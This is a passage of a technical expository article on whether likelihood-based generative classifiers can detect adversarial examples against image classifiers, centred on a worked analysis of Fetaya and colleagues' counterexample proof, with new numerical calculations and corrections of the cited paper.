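# Can likelihood-based generative classifiers detect adversarial examples?

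## How a generative classifier labels an input and rejects one

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture's pixel values and returns a label, such as "cat" or "truck". Neural networks do this accurately on ordinary pictures, but an attacker can usually change the pixels, often too slightly for a person to see, so that the network returns a wrong label. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. The problem is more than a decade old, and neural networks remain far less robust than human vision, as Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli note in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026).

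Generative classifiers are one proposed remedy for adversarial examples. Most classifiers learn only which label goes with which picture, but a generative classifier learns how likely a picture is under each class, such as cat or truck. It chooses the label that makes the picture most likely, and it can refuse to label a picture that is unlikely under every class. If adversarial examples are unlikely under every class, this rule would catch them. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma built classifiers of this kind in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (2019) and reported encouraging results. Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues then proved in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (2019) that even a near-perfect model is not guaranteed to detect adversarial examples.

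### Labelling by Bayes' rule

A discriminative classifier learns p(y|x), the probability of each label y given the input x, directly. A generative classifier learns p(x|y), the likelihood of the input given the class. Bayes' rule converts the one into the other:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

Here p(y) is the prior, the probability of class y before observing the input. The numerator is the joint likelihood p(x,y), the model's density for input x with label y. The denominator is the marginal likelihood p(x), the sum of the joint likelihoods over all labels.

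Suppose there are two classes, cat and dog, each with prior 0.5, and two inputs for which a model gives these invented values:

| Input | Likelihood given cat | Likelihood given dog | Marginal likelihood | Probability of dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.000002 | 0.000008 | 0.000005 | 0.8 |

For input A, the joint likelihoods are 0.01 and 0.04. They sum to a marginal likelihood of 0.05, so the more likely label has probability 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.8. Input B gets the same label with the same probability, although its marginal likelihood is ten thousand times lower. A discriminative classifier that had learned p(y|x) perfectly would also return 0.8 for both inputs, but it would not estimate how likely either input is. The detection methods discussed below depend on that estimate.

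A neural classifier usually ends in a softmax, which exponentiates one number per class, called a logit, and divides each result by the total. In a generative classifier, the logit for each class is log p(x,y), the log joint likelihood of the input and that class. Li and colleagues point out that many existing attacks can therefore be run on a generative classifier without modification, and that a detector can use the logits as likelihoods.

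A generative classifier has to evaluate p(x|y) once for every class, so its computation grows in proportion to the number of classes, as *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) notes. *Generative Robust Classification* (2022) points out that it also has to solve a harder problem than the task requires, because much of the structure in a class of images has little bearing on the label. Ng and Jordan compared naive Bayes, a generative method, with logistic regression, its discriminative counterpart, in older work that *Discriminative classification with generative features* (2025) summarises. Logistic regression tended to reach a lower error given enough data, though naive Bayes could approach its own error limit with less data. Naive Bayes assumes that pixels are independent of one another given the class, which describes photographs poorly, so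 work in this field uses deep generative models instead.

### Measuring and modelling likelihood

The standard measure of how far a model q is from the true distribution p is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p‖q) = average over p of log [p(x) / q(x)]

The KL divergence is zero when p and q agree, and it is measured in nats with natural logarithms or bits with base 2. Its value depends on the order of p and q. If p is a fair coin and q gives heads a probability of 0.9, KL(p‖q) is 0.51 nats and KL(q‖p) is 0.37 nats. Most of the models below train by maximum likelihood, which means adjusting q to maximise the average log-likelihood of the training data. Since p is fixed, this is the same as minimising KL(p‖q). The average is over real data, so the objective heavily penalises a model for giving real images a low likelihood. A detector also needs the model to give a low likelihood to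 images that never occur, but the objective penalises a high likelihood there only indirectly, because that probability is then unavailable for real images.

Papers usually report likelihoods in bits per dimension, which is the negative log-likelihood in bits divided by the number of values in the input. A lower value means the model assigns the data a higher likelihood. The division makes large differences in likelihood look small. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so a gap of 0.01 bits per dimension is about 31 bits in total, or a factor of nearly two billion in likelihood.

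Five families of model supply these likelihoods. A variational autoencoder models each image as generated from a short hidden code z. The exact likelihood is an integral over all possible codes, which is intractable, so a second network q(z|x,y) generates plausible codes for a given image. Training maximises the average of log [p(x,z,y) / q(z|x,y)] over those codes. This quantity is the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which never exceeds log p(x,y). The classifiers of Li and colleagues belong to this family and estimate each likelihood from ten sampled codes at test time.

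A normalizing flow passes the image through a chain of invertible functions until it becomes a vector z with a simple distribution such as a Gaussian. Its likelihood is exact:

log p(x) = log p(z) + Σ log |det Jᵢ|

Jᵢ is the matrix of derivatives of step i, and the sum corrects for how much the steps stretch or squeeze space. Fetaya and colleagues turn a flow into a classifier by giving each class its own Gaussian in the space of z. Autoregressive models also compute the likelihood exactly. PixelCNN, the best known in this area, goes through the pixels row by row, predicts each one from those before it, and multiplies the resulting probabilities.

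An energy-based model gives each input a score whose exponential is proportional to the input's density. Computing the constant of proportionality would require summing over every possible image, so the model can rank inputs by density but does not give their true likelihoods. *Generative Robust Classification* builds its classifier from such unnormalised densities.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images at many noise levels. Its exact likelihood is intractable, but its denoising error gives a lower bound on the log-likelihood, called the ELBO. A diffusion classifier adds known noise to the input, runs the denoiser with each class label, and returns the label for which the predicted noise has the smallest average squared error. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) found that generative classifiers, including diffusion-based ones, have advantages over discriminative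 ones on data that differ from the training set. It also describes the compute needed to run them as currently impractical.

### Attackers, budgets and datasets

Salvatore and colleagues give the usual formal definition of an attack. Given an input x with correct label y, the attacker looks for a perturbation δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, that makes the classifier give x + δ a label other than y. The bound ε is called the perturbation budget, and the norm ‖·‖ measures the size of the perturbation. The L0 norm counts the pixels changed, L2 is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, and L-infinity is the largest change to any single value.

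With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the most common budget for small colour images is 8/255 in L-infinity, which lets every value change by up to about 3% of its range. If all 3,072 values in a 32×32 image change by that much, the perturbation has an L2 length of about 1.74, so the same numerical budget allows much larger changes in L-infinity than in L2.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs for which no perturbation within the budget produces a wrong label. Nobody can test every such perturbation, so researchers run a set of strong attacks and count the inputs that the classifier still labels correctly under all of them. This gives an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, which a better attack can only lower.

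Most of this literature uses MNIST or CIFAR-10. MNIST has 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels each, with pale strokes on a uniform black background. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images, 32 by 32 pixels each, of ten kinds of object and animal in natural surroundings. Each dataset includes 10,000 test images.

Attacks on a classifier with a detector differ in how much the attacker knows about the detector. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) distinguish a zero-knowledge attacker, who targets the classifier without knowing that a detector exists, from a perfect-knowledge attacker, who has the detector's parameters and tries to fool the classifier and detector together. A third attacker, with knowledge between these extremes, knows the type of detector and how it was trained but does not have the trained detector. An attack designed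 for a particular defence is called an adaptive attack. A common method is to add a penalty to the attacker's objective that becomes zero once the detector accepts the input.

A detector can fail completely once the attacker knows about it. One of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested caught 98.5% of attacks on MNIST when the attacker did not know about it, but none when the attacker did. Evading it raised the average L2 change the attacker needed only from 2.05 to 2.26. This detector was a network trained to recognise adversarial examples and did not use likelihood, but a detection rate for a likelihood-based detector also means little unless we know whether the attacker knew about the detector.

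### Three rules for rejecting an input

Li and colleagues propose three detection rules, each of which compares a score with a threshold. Marginal detection rejects inputs that are unlikely whatever their label:

reject x if −log p(x) > m + αs

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of −log p(x) over the training data, and α sets how strict the rule is. If m is 1,000 nats, s is 50 and α is 2, the classifier rejects any input whose −log p(x) is above 1,100.

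Logit detection looks at the input together with the label F(x) that the classifier has just given it:

reject x if −log p(x, F(x)) > m(c) + αs(c), where c = F(x)

The mean and standard deviation now come from training images of class c alone. The paper's example is a picture of a cat that an attacker has altered so that the classifier labels it "dog". Under a perfect model, either the picture really is ambiguous or its joint likelihood with "dog" is far below that of normal dog pictures.

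When the generative model is also the classifier, the two rules use similar scores, log p(x) and log p(x, F(x)). F(x) is then the label with the largest joint likelihood, so p(x, F(x)) is at least p(x) divided by the number of classes. With ten classes, the two scores differ by at most 2.3 nats, and logit detection mainly adds a separate threshold for each class. It adds much more when F is a different network, because that network may output a label to which the generative model assigns a very low likelihood.

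Divergence detection ignores likelihood and examines the output probabilities. For each class c it stores the average probability vector P(c) that the classifier produces on training images of that class. A new input with label c and probability vector P(x) fails if the two vectors are too far apart:

reject x if D[P(c)‖P(x)] > m(c) + αs(c)

D can be the KL divergence or another distance, and m(c) and s(c) describe its normal range. This rule detects inputs near the border between two classes, where the classifier is uncertain. It works equally well with a discriminative classifier, so any success is not evidence for generative modelling.

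Any rejection threshold is a tradeoff between missing attacks and wrongly rejecting clean images. Li and colleagues set theirs to reject 5% of clean training images. Fetaya and colleagues use fixed thresholds of 1.4 bits per dimension for MNIST, which every clean test image passes, and 4.0 for CIFAR-10, which only 78.6% pass. Rejecting about a fifth of clean images is a serious drawback even when there are no attacks.

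*PixelDefend* (Song et al., 2017) ranks the new input's likelihood among those of the N training images, which avoids assuming that scores cluster around a mean. It then computes a p-value, (T + 1)/(N + 1), where T is the number of training images that are no likelier than the input. If 499 of 50,000 training images are no likelier than the input, the p-value is about 0.01.

All of these rules reject inputs that are too unlikely. Li and colleagues mention a second threshold that would also reject inputs with suspiciously high likelihood, because earlier work had found generative models that assign higher likelihood to data from outside their training distribution than to data from within it. They do not test this second threshold.

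### Why likelihood might expose an attack

The main argument that a density model could detect adversarial examples is geometrical. Natural images occupy a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel arrays, and researchers picture that part as a thin curved surface called the data manifold. An attacker chooses a perturbation for its effect on a classifier, without regard to this surface, so the perturbation should move the image off the surface and into a region where a good density model assigns low values. Salvatore and colleagues estimate how much room there is off the surface. By one measure of dimension, the natural images of a CIFAR-10 class vary in about 10 directions, while the inputs that a standard network assigns to that class with over 90% confidence vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 available.

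Song and colleagues trained a PixelCNN on clean CIFAR-10 images and measured the likelihood of images that four attacks had altered to fool a separate classifier. The attacks could change each colour value by at most 8 on the 0–255 scale. The altered images were typically several orders of magnitude less likely than clean ones, although the PixelCNN was trained without any information about the attacks or the classifier.

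The test is limited in two ways. Random noise of the same size also lowered the likelihood while reducing the classifier's accuracy much less, so the score responds to disturbance in general. The attackers also ignored the density model. The same researchers built PixelDefend, a defence that uses the PixelCNN to shift images slightly towards regions of higher likelihood before classification. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, attacked the defended system as a whole and cut its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 75% to under 10%. That result concerns repairing images rather than rejecting them, but it makes the original test much less reassuring.

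The off-manifold assumption is still in use. *GeoDetect* (2026) uses it to detect attacks on models that handle both images and text, and reports that attacks push a model's internal vectors in directions that are rare in clean data.

A generative model has to account for every pixel, which Fetaya and colleagues give as one reason to expect it to be harder to fool than a discriminative classifier. A discriminative classifier can discard anything in the image that does not help separate the classes, and it can also rely on faint patterns that happen to help. Li and colleagues add that a generative classifier uses the same model for classification and detection. When a defender adds a separate density model to a discriminative network, the two may rely on different features, and an attacker can exploit the mismatch.

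Another argument for detection is based on the classifier's accuracy. Likelihood under a model without class labels was already known to be a poor way to detect data unlike the training data, but Fetaya and colleagues explain why labels might help. For the classifier to be accurate, the likelihood of an image given its class has to fall as the image moves towards the decision boundary, the border where the label changes. An attacker who wants a new label must cross that border, and so might have to enter a region of low likelihood.

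This argument is weak because Bayes' rule depends only on the ratio between the class likelihoods. A classifier can be highly accurate even if p(x|cat) rises along the path while p(x|dog) barely changes, in which case the marginal likelihood never falls. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained models leave a region of low likelihood between their classes.

### Worst cases, average cases and wrong labels

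Fetaya and colleagues distinguish three things that a robust generative classifier should detect. Worst-case outliers are adversarial examples, which an opponent chooses to defeat the model and its detector. Average-case outliers are abnormal inputs that arise without an opponent, such as a blend of two images from different classes. The third is an ordinary input with the wrong label.

Write s(x) for the score of a detector and τ for its threshold. Success against worst-case outliers at a clean input x with label y is a condition on every point within the budget:

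for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, either F(x + δ) = y or s(x + δ) > τ

Success against average-case outliers is a statement about a distribution r of abnormal inputs:

the probability that s(x′) > τ, for x′ drawn from r, is at least 1 − β

β is the miss rate that the user will tolerate. The same contrast appears in training objectives. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, set the largest loss over all allowed perturbations beside the mean loss over randomly drawn ones, and propose a compromise that disregards a small fraction of the worst.

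A low miss rate does not mean the condition holds at every point. A detector that misses one perturbation in a million passes almost any random test but fails completely against an attacker who can search for that perturbation. In high dimensions, random noise is much less effective than a chosen perturbation. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that, when the decision boundary is not too curved, noise in a random direction must be about √d times as long to change the label as the smallest perturbation that does, where d is the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 image, that factor is about 55.

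Detectors show the same gap in practice. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) examined a discriminative classifier trained to give low confidence to images from outside its classes. They measured its AUC, the percentage chance that it is more confident on a random CIFAR-10 image than on a random image from outside those classes. Random guessing scores 50. The classifier scored 92.4 against unaltered images from CIFAR-100, a related dataset with other classes. When an attacker could alter each CIFAR-100 image by up to 0.01 in L-infinity, a change that is hardly visible, the score fell to 11.0, which means the classifier was usually more confident on the altered images than on CIFAR-10 images.

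The converse also fails, because a model could satisfy the worst-case condition around every test image and still give a high likelihood to blends of those images. The condition covers only a small neighbourhood around each clean input, and most abnormal inputs lie far outside all of these neighbourhoods. For example, blending a pixel of value 0.2 equally with one of value 0.8 changes each by 0.3, nearly ten times the usual budget of 8/255.

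Pairing an ordinary image with a wrong label is a different test. Marginal detection can't catch the error because the image itself is normal, so only the joint likelihood p(x,y) can reveal it. This test is relevant to attacks because an adversarial example is essentially a normal image with a wrong label and a small perturbation. If a model gives a clean picture of a cat almost the same likelihood under "dog" as under "cat", the wrong label contributes almost nothing to detection. The detector must then rely on the perturbation, which the attacker controls.

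## Proof that a near-perfect model can miss attacks

Li and colleagues' case for likelihood-based detection assumes that the model's density accurately approximates the true one, but they do not specify in what sense it must be accurate. Fetaya and colleagues proved that a small KL divergence, the usual measure, does not guarantee detection, even when it is small in both directions. An early version of their paper, *Conditional Generative Models are not Robust* (Fetaya, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2019), gave the same construction.

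### What Proposition 1 states

In this proof, Δ is the perturbation budget, measured in L2. ε is an upper bound on the KL divergence between the data and the model. δ is the small probability that a confident label is wrong.

Proposition 1 says that for any choice of these three numbers, however small, there is a data distribution p and a model q, in a space of high enough dimension, for which KL(p‖q) and KL(q‖p) are both below ε. Yet more than a third of the inputs drawn from p have an adversarial example within distance Δ that meets these conditions:

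- The model labels the original input correctly, and both p and q give that label a probability of at least 1 − δ.
- The altered input still has the same true label, with probability above 1 − δ under p.
- The model gives the altered input the other label, also with probability above 1 − δ.
- The model's density at the altered input is at least the median density, so a rule that rejects low likelihoods accepts it.

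Two further conditions exclude trivial cases. One requires the data to be spread out, because Δ would not be a small change if all the data fitted inside a ball of radius Δ. The other is meant to exclude pathological sets of mistakes, such as a set containing only points with rational coordinates.

The result is surprising because a small KL divergence means that p and q give similar probabilities to every event. By Pinsker's inequality, the two probabilities differ by at most √(KL/2), which is about 7 percentage points for a divergence of 0.01 nats. The true difference is often far smaller. The model's confident mistakes must therefore be rare among clean inputs.

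A discriminative classifier that rarely makes mistakes can still have one close to almost every input, because a region with low probability can have a very large volume. With a generative classifier and a detector, undetected mistakes must lie where the density is high, and a region with high density and low probability must have a small volume. Fetaya and colleagues point out that many inputs can still lie within Δ of such a region, even if its shape is reasonable. In high dimensions, extending a region by a small distance on all sides can multiply its volume by an enormous factor, even when the region is a ball.

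### The data and the model

The construction has two classes, 0 and 1, each with prior 1/2, in a space of d dimensions. Write U(a,b) for the uniform distribution over all points whose distance from the origin lies between a and b. U(0,1) is then uniform over the unit ball, and U(1,1+Δ) is uniform over a thin shell around it. The data follow

p(x|0) = λ₁ U(0,1) + (1 − λ₁) U(1,1+Δ)

p(x|1) = λ₂ U(0,1) + (1 − λ₂) U(2,3)

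Both weights are small, so almost all of class 0 lies in the thin shell and almost all of class 1 lies in a separate shell further out. A few members of each class fall in the unit ball. Most of those belong to class 0 because λ₁ is much larger than λ₂, so 0 is the right label for any point there.

The model is

q(x|0) = U(0,1+Δ)

q(x|1) = p(x|1)

The model is exact for class 1. For class 0, it spreads the probability evenly over the whole ball of radius 1+Δ, without dividing it into ball and shell. In high dimensions, nearly all the volume of that larger ball is in its outer shell, so the model still correctly puts nearly all of class 0's probability there. Its only error is giving class 0 too little probability in the unit ball.

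Let C be the volume of the unit ball in d dimensions, and let V = (1+Δ)^d, which is how many times larger the ball of radius 1+Δ is. The class densities, in multiples of 1/C, are:

| Region | Class 0, data | Class 0, model | Class 1, data and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit ball | λ₁ | 1/V | λ₂ |
| Thin shell, 1 to 1+Δ | (1 − λ₁)/(V − 1) | 1/V | 0 |
| Outer shell, 2 to 3 | 0 | 0 | (1 − λ₂)/(3^d − 2^d) |

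The attack takes a class 0 input from the thin shell and moves it straight towards the origin until it enters the unit ball. Every point of the shell is within Δ of the ball, so the budget is always large enough.

### The label inside the unit ball

With equal priors, Bayes' rule divides one class density by the sum of the two. In the unit ball the first row of the table gives

p(0|x) = λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂)

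q(0|x) = (1/V) / (1/V + λ₂) = 1 / (1 + λ₂V)

Class 0 is more likely under the data distribution when λ₁ is much larger than λ₂, and class 1 is more likely under the model when λ₂V is much larger than 1. Both conditions can hold at once because V grows exponentially with the dimension, so λ₂V can be huge even when λ₂ is tiny.

For the true label to have probability at least 1 − δ, λ₂ can be at most λ₁δ/(1 − δ), and the proof sets it equal to that. For the model to give the true label a probability of at most δ, λ₂V must be at least (1 − δ)/δ. Substituting the first into the second gives a lower limit on λ₁:

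λ₁ ≥ ((1 − δ)/δ)² / (1+Δ)^d

If λ₁ were smaller, class 0 would be so rare in the unit ball that the flattened model would not be confidently wrong about the label there.

### Both divergences

An upper limit on λ₁ comes from the requirement that the model be nearly perfect. The chain rule for KL divergence splits the divergence between the joint distributions into a part for the labels and an average over the classes. The labels have the same priors in p and q, and class 1 is exact, so the joint divergence is half the divergence for class 0. (Fetaya and colleagues leave out the factor of one half, which only makes their bounds more cautious.)

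Within class 0, the data and the model are each uniform inside the unit ball and uniform inside the thin shell. They differ only in how they divide the probability between the two. The data put λ₁ in the ball and the model puts 1/V there, so the divergence is the same as between two biased coins:

KL(p‖q) for class 0 = λ₁ log(λ₁V) + (1 − λ₁) log[(1 − λ₁)/(1 − 1/V)]

Since λ₁ is larger than 1/V, the second term is negative. The first is less than λ₁ log V, because λ₁ is below 1. That leaves

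KL(p‖q) < λ₁ d log(1+Δ)

In the other direction,

KL(q‖p) for class 0 = (1/V) log[1/(λ₁V)] + (1 − 1/V) log[(1 − 1/V)/(1 − λ₁)]

Here the first term is negative and the second is less than log[1/(1 − λ₁)]. This divergence is therefore below ε whenever λ₁ < 1 − e^(−ε), and for small ε, λ₁ < ε/2 is enough. The limit from KL(p‖q) is stricter in every case of interest, so it is enough to meet that one.

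The classes need to overlap because the second direction, KL(q‖p), is infinite if the model assigns any probability to a combination of input and label that never occurs in the data. For the model to place class 1 inputs in the unit ball while keeping this divergence finite, the data must have some class 1 inputs there too.

### Why high dimension leaves room for λ₁

Combining the two limits gives the condition on which the proof rests:

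((1 − δ)/δ)² (1+Δ)^(−d) < λ₁ < ε / (d log(1+Δ))

The left side shrinks exponentially as d grows, while the right side shrinks only in proportion to 1/d. The left side is therefore smaller than the right when d is large enough, no matter how strict the three tolerances are, and any λ₁ between the two sides completes the construction.

The same density error can reverse the label while adding little to the KL divergence. In the unit ball, the model understates the density of class 0 by a factor of λ₁V. Bayes' rule uses this factor directly, so an exponentially large error completely reverses the label. KL divergence uses the factor's logarithm, which grows only linearly with d, and multiplies it by λ₁, the small probability that a class 0 input lies in the ball. A modest reduction in λ₁ is therefore enough to keep the divergence below ε. Reducing λ₁ does not protect inputs in the thin shell,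 which all remain within Δ of the unit ball however few inputs the ball contains.

Taking logarithms gives the dimension required:

d log(1+Δ) > 2 log[(1 − δ)/δ] + log(1/ε) + log[d log(1+Δ)]

The bound printed in Proposition 1 has a sign error. Its numerator is log[δ/(1+δ)] + log(1/ε), and the first term becomes more negative as δ shrinks, so a more confident mistake appears to need fewer dimensions. When δ and ε are both 0.01, the printed expression is slightly negative. The error does not affect the proof, because the inequality above is correct and has a solution for every choice of tolerances.

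The paper gives no numerical values. Solving the inequality for a few tolerances gives these minimum dimensions:

| Budget Δ | Doubt δ | Divergence limit ε, in nats | Smallest d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 175 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 226 |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 276 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1,669 |

Reducing the model's KL divergence by a factor of 100 raises the required dimension d only from 175 to 226. The budget Δ has a much larger effect, because d is roughly proportional to 1/Δ when Δ is small. All of these dimensions are below the 3,072 of a CIFAR-10 image. With 3,072 dimensions and a budget of 0.1, the construction works for any ε down to about 10^(−120) nats, so no realistic improvement in average likelihood would rule it out.

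### An example in 3,072 dimensions

The following figures are also new calculations from the paper's formulas. They still use Δ = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.01 nats, with the dimension of a CIFAR-10 image, which is 3,072. The upper limit on λ₁ is then about 0.000034, so λ₁ = 0.00003 is allowed, and λ₂ = λ₁/99 is about 0.0000003. The volume ratio V is 1.1^3072, or about 10^127.

This model is almost perfect on clean data. It misclassifies only the class 0 inputs that fall in the unit ball, which make up 1.5 of every 100,000 inputs. Its KL divergence, KL(p‖q), is about 0.004 nats, and the reverse divergence is about 0.000015 nats. In bits per dimension, the unit papers usually report, the model's average log-likelihood is about 0.000002 below the best possible. For comparison, Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) observe in *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models* that the log-likelihoods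 of different models on 32×32 images can differ by thousands of nats.

Nevertheless, an attacker can defeat the model on about half of all inputs, the class 0 inputs in the thin shell, by shrinking every coordinate by about 9%. In 3,072 dimensions, these inputs lie on average only 0.0004 inside the shell's outer edge, so the attacker needs nearly the whole budget. After the attack, the true label is still 0 with probability 0.99, but the model assigns label 0 a probability below 10^(−120).

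The attack also raises the likelihood. The model's density is 1/(2CV) in the thin shell and (1/V + λ₂)/(2C) in the unit ball, so the log-likelihood increases by log(1 + λ₂V), which is about 278 nats, or 0.13 bits per dimension. The true density also increases along the same path, by about 282 nats, so the model's increase is not an error. The true density is higher in the unit ball because the few inputs there occupy a vastly smaller volume than the many in the shell. A detector that flags unlikely inputs would therefore miss the altered input even if it used the true density.

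Random noise would not reveal the weakness. In so many dimensions, a random perturbation is almost perpendicular to the line from the origin to the input, so noise of length 0.1 moves the input to a distance of about 1.104 from the origin, just outside the support of class 0. The model's density there is zero, so the detector rejects the result. Only directions very close to the inward one reach the ball, and random sampling practically never finds them. A gradient-based attack would also have trouble, because the densities are flat within each region. The proposition concerns whether adversarial examples exist, not how hard they are to find with a general-purpose attack.

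A held-out test set is unlikely to expose the fault either. Among 10,000 test inputs, the expected number of class 0 inputs in the unit ball is 0.15, so there is an 86% chance that the test set contains none. In that case the flawed model scores about 0.15 nats better than the true distribution over the test set, because it assigns less probability to the ball. If the test set contained a single class 0 input from the ball, the flawed model would instead score about 282 nats worse.

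### Rejecting high likelihoods as well

All of this assumes a detector that rejects only low likelihoods, as was the norm when Fetaya and colleagues wrote. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) reported that they knew of no earlier density-threshold method that treated an abnormally high density as a sign of an outlier.

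In a d-dimensional Gaussian with unit variance in each direction, the density is highest at the mean, but almost all samples lie at a distance of about √d from it. For d = 3,072, that distance is about 55, and the density at the mean is about e^1536 times the density where the samples lie. A point at the mean therefore has the highest likelihood, even though it is almost certainly not a sample from the distribution. Samples fall instead in the typical set, the set of points whose negative log-likelihood is close to its average value.

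Their test takes a batch of inputs, averages −log q(x) over the batch, and compares this average with the average over the training data. It rejects the batch if the two differ by more than a threshold in either direction. They set the threshold by repeatedly drawing batches from held-out clean data and recording how much the average varies. With a batch of one input, the test is a two-sided version of marginal detection.

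In the published counterexample, a defender can stop every attack described above by rejecting inputs whose density exceeds a threshold. The unit ball has the highest density anywhere in the data, so the defender can set the threshold between the density of the thin shell and that of the ball. This would also reject the clean inputs in the ball, but they are about 1.5 in 100,000 clean inputs, and the model mislabels 99% of them.

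The defender does have to choose the threshold carefully. The two main groups of clean inputs differ in log-likelihood by about 3,080 nats, because the outer shell of class 1 is much larger than the thin shell of class 0. The standard deviation over all the data is about 1,540 nats, and the log-likelihood in the unit ball is 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, so a two-sided rule that accepts inputs within two standard deviations of the mean would accept the attack. Thresholds based on ranks, or a separate threshold for each predicted class, would catch it easily.

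A small change to the data removes this escape. The change is not in the paper, but it uses the same method. Replace the outer shell of class 1 with a distant region whose volume is W = (1 − λ₂)/λ₂ unit balls, and spread the remaining 1 − λ₂ of class 1 uniformly over it. The density of class 1 in that region is

(1 − λ₂) / (WC) = λ₂/C

which is exactly its density in the unit ball. In the example W is about 3.3 million. That sounds large, but in 3,072 dimensions a single ball of radius 1.005 has this volume, and it can sit anywhere well away from the rest of the data, for instance with its centre five units from the origin.

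The rest of the proof is unchanged. The model is still exact for class 1, so the divergences are the same, and the labels in the unit ball depend only on densities that have not changed. But an attacked input now has the same likelihood under class 1 as ordinary members of that class, which make up half of all clean data. An upper threshold low enough to reject the attacked input would also reject nearly all of class 1.

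The typicality test fails on single inputs for the same reason. The average of −log q(x) lies midway between the values for the two classes, which are 278 nats apart. Every ordinary input is therefore about 139 nats from the average, and a threshold that accepts ordinary inputs must also accept the attacked ones. Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation, which is that their test can fail when the typical set of the foreign data lies inside that of the model. A large batch of only attacked inputs would stand out, but so would one of only clean class 1 inputs.

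A rule that used the losing class's likelihood could still detect the attack, because the model's likelihood under class 0 is tiny in the unit ball and exactly zero in the distant region. To remove this difference, we can place a share W/(V + W) of class 0's probability in the distant region, in both the data and the model, and scale down the rest to match. This share is about 10^(−121), so it has no practical effect on the data and slightly reduces both divergences. Both class likelihoods are then identical at an attacked input and at an ordinary class 1 input. Any rule computed from those likelihoods alone, including all three rules of Li and colleagues, must therefore give the same result for both.

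A detector that uses information besides likelihood could still succeed, for example by looking for training images near the input. An attacked input is about 1.5 units from typical class 0 training examples and more than five units from typical class 1 examples, so its label would look suspect. The modified example shows a limit only on likelihood as a detection score.

### The scope of the proof

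Proposition 1 rules out any guarantee, valid for all data distributions, that a likelihood threshold will catch the attacks whenever the KL divergence is below some ε. A valid guarantee needs a further assumption about the data, the model or both. In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) similarly conclude that likelihood-based anomaly detection depends on strong, implicit assumptions, even when the density is estimated without error.

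The proposition does not show that detection fails on every distribution. Fetaya and colleagues chose the data and the model together so that the model's one small error would do the most damage. Another model with the same divergence could have its error somewhere harmless. The data in the example can also be classified robustly. A classifier that labels everything within 1.1 of the origin as class 0 withstands every attack within the data's support and misclassifies fewer than two in ten million clean inputs.

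The proof does not directly address natural images, whose classes appear to be better separated than those in the counterexample, which overlap in the unit ball. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) examined four image datasets and found that images of different classes are much further apart than the size of a typical adversarial perturbation. It also proves that a classifier that is both accurate and robust always exists for data separated in this way.

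This protection is weaker than it appears, because measurements on a finite dataset cannot rule out a very rare overlap between the classes. A sample of 60,000 inputs from the example in 3,072 dimensions has a 99% chance of containing no class 1 input in the unit ball. In a sample without one, the two classes would be at least 0.9 apart, which is nine times the attacker's budget, so the dataset would pass a test of separation.

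More importantly, the overlap is needed only to keep KL(q‖p) finite. Maximum likelihood minimises KL(p‖q) instead, as the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on generative models explains. If we remove class 1 from the unit ball in the data but leave the model unchanged, the classes in the data no longer overlap. KL(q‖p) becomes infinite, but KL(p‖q) stays at about 0.004 nats and the same attack succeeds. A model trained by maximum likelihood could therefore have this fault even on perfectly separated classes.

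Fetaya and colleagues obscure this point by swapping the two directions in the discussion before their proof. They write that maximum likelihood minimises KL(q‖p), and that KL(p‖q) is infinite for an imperfect classifier on adversarial spheres, an earlier test case with two classes that do not overlap. Maximum likelihood actually minimises KL(p‖q), as they state correctly in a later section, and the infinite divergence is KL(q‖p). The error does not affect Proposition 1, which bounds both divergences.

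The condition meant to exclude pathological examples also has a minor problem. It requires that the "total variation of the distribution" can be made as small as desired, which the proof bases on the shrinking surface area of spheres in high dimensions. If total variation has its usual meaning for a function, the accumulated size of all its changes, the condition is false for the density of class 0. The jump at the edge of the thin shell alone contributes about d/(1+Δ), which is roughly 2,800 in the example and grows with the dimension. The condition's purpose is still met, because the model's mistakes fill one solid ball and are not scattered through the space.

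The argument of Li and colleagues would hold if the model were accurate at every point. Let log q(x,y) be within η nats of log p(x,y) for every label, at every input that the detector accepts. The model's difference in log-likelihood between any two labels is then within 2η of the true difference. If an input's true label has probability 0.99, the true difference between that label and any other is at least 4.6 nats, so the model labels the input correctly whenever η is below 2.3. In the counterexample, the model is off by 282 nats throughout the unit ball. This error adds little to the KL divergence, which is an average over the data, because the data almost never fall in the unit ball. An attacker can still choose an input there.

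## Other theoretical limits on detection

Proposition 1 does not cover other data, a better model or a different detection rule. Several other theorems address these cases, but most concern classifiers or anomalies in general, and some are less relevant to likelihood detectors than their papers' titles suggest.

### Errors that lie on the data manifold

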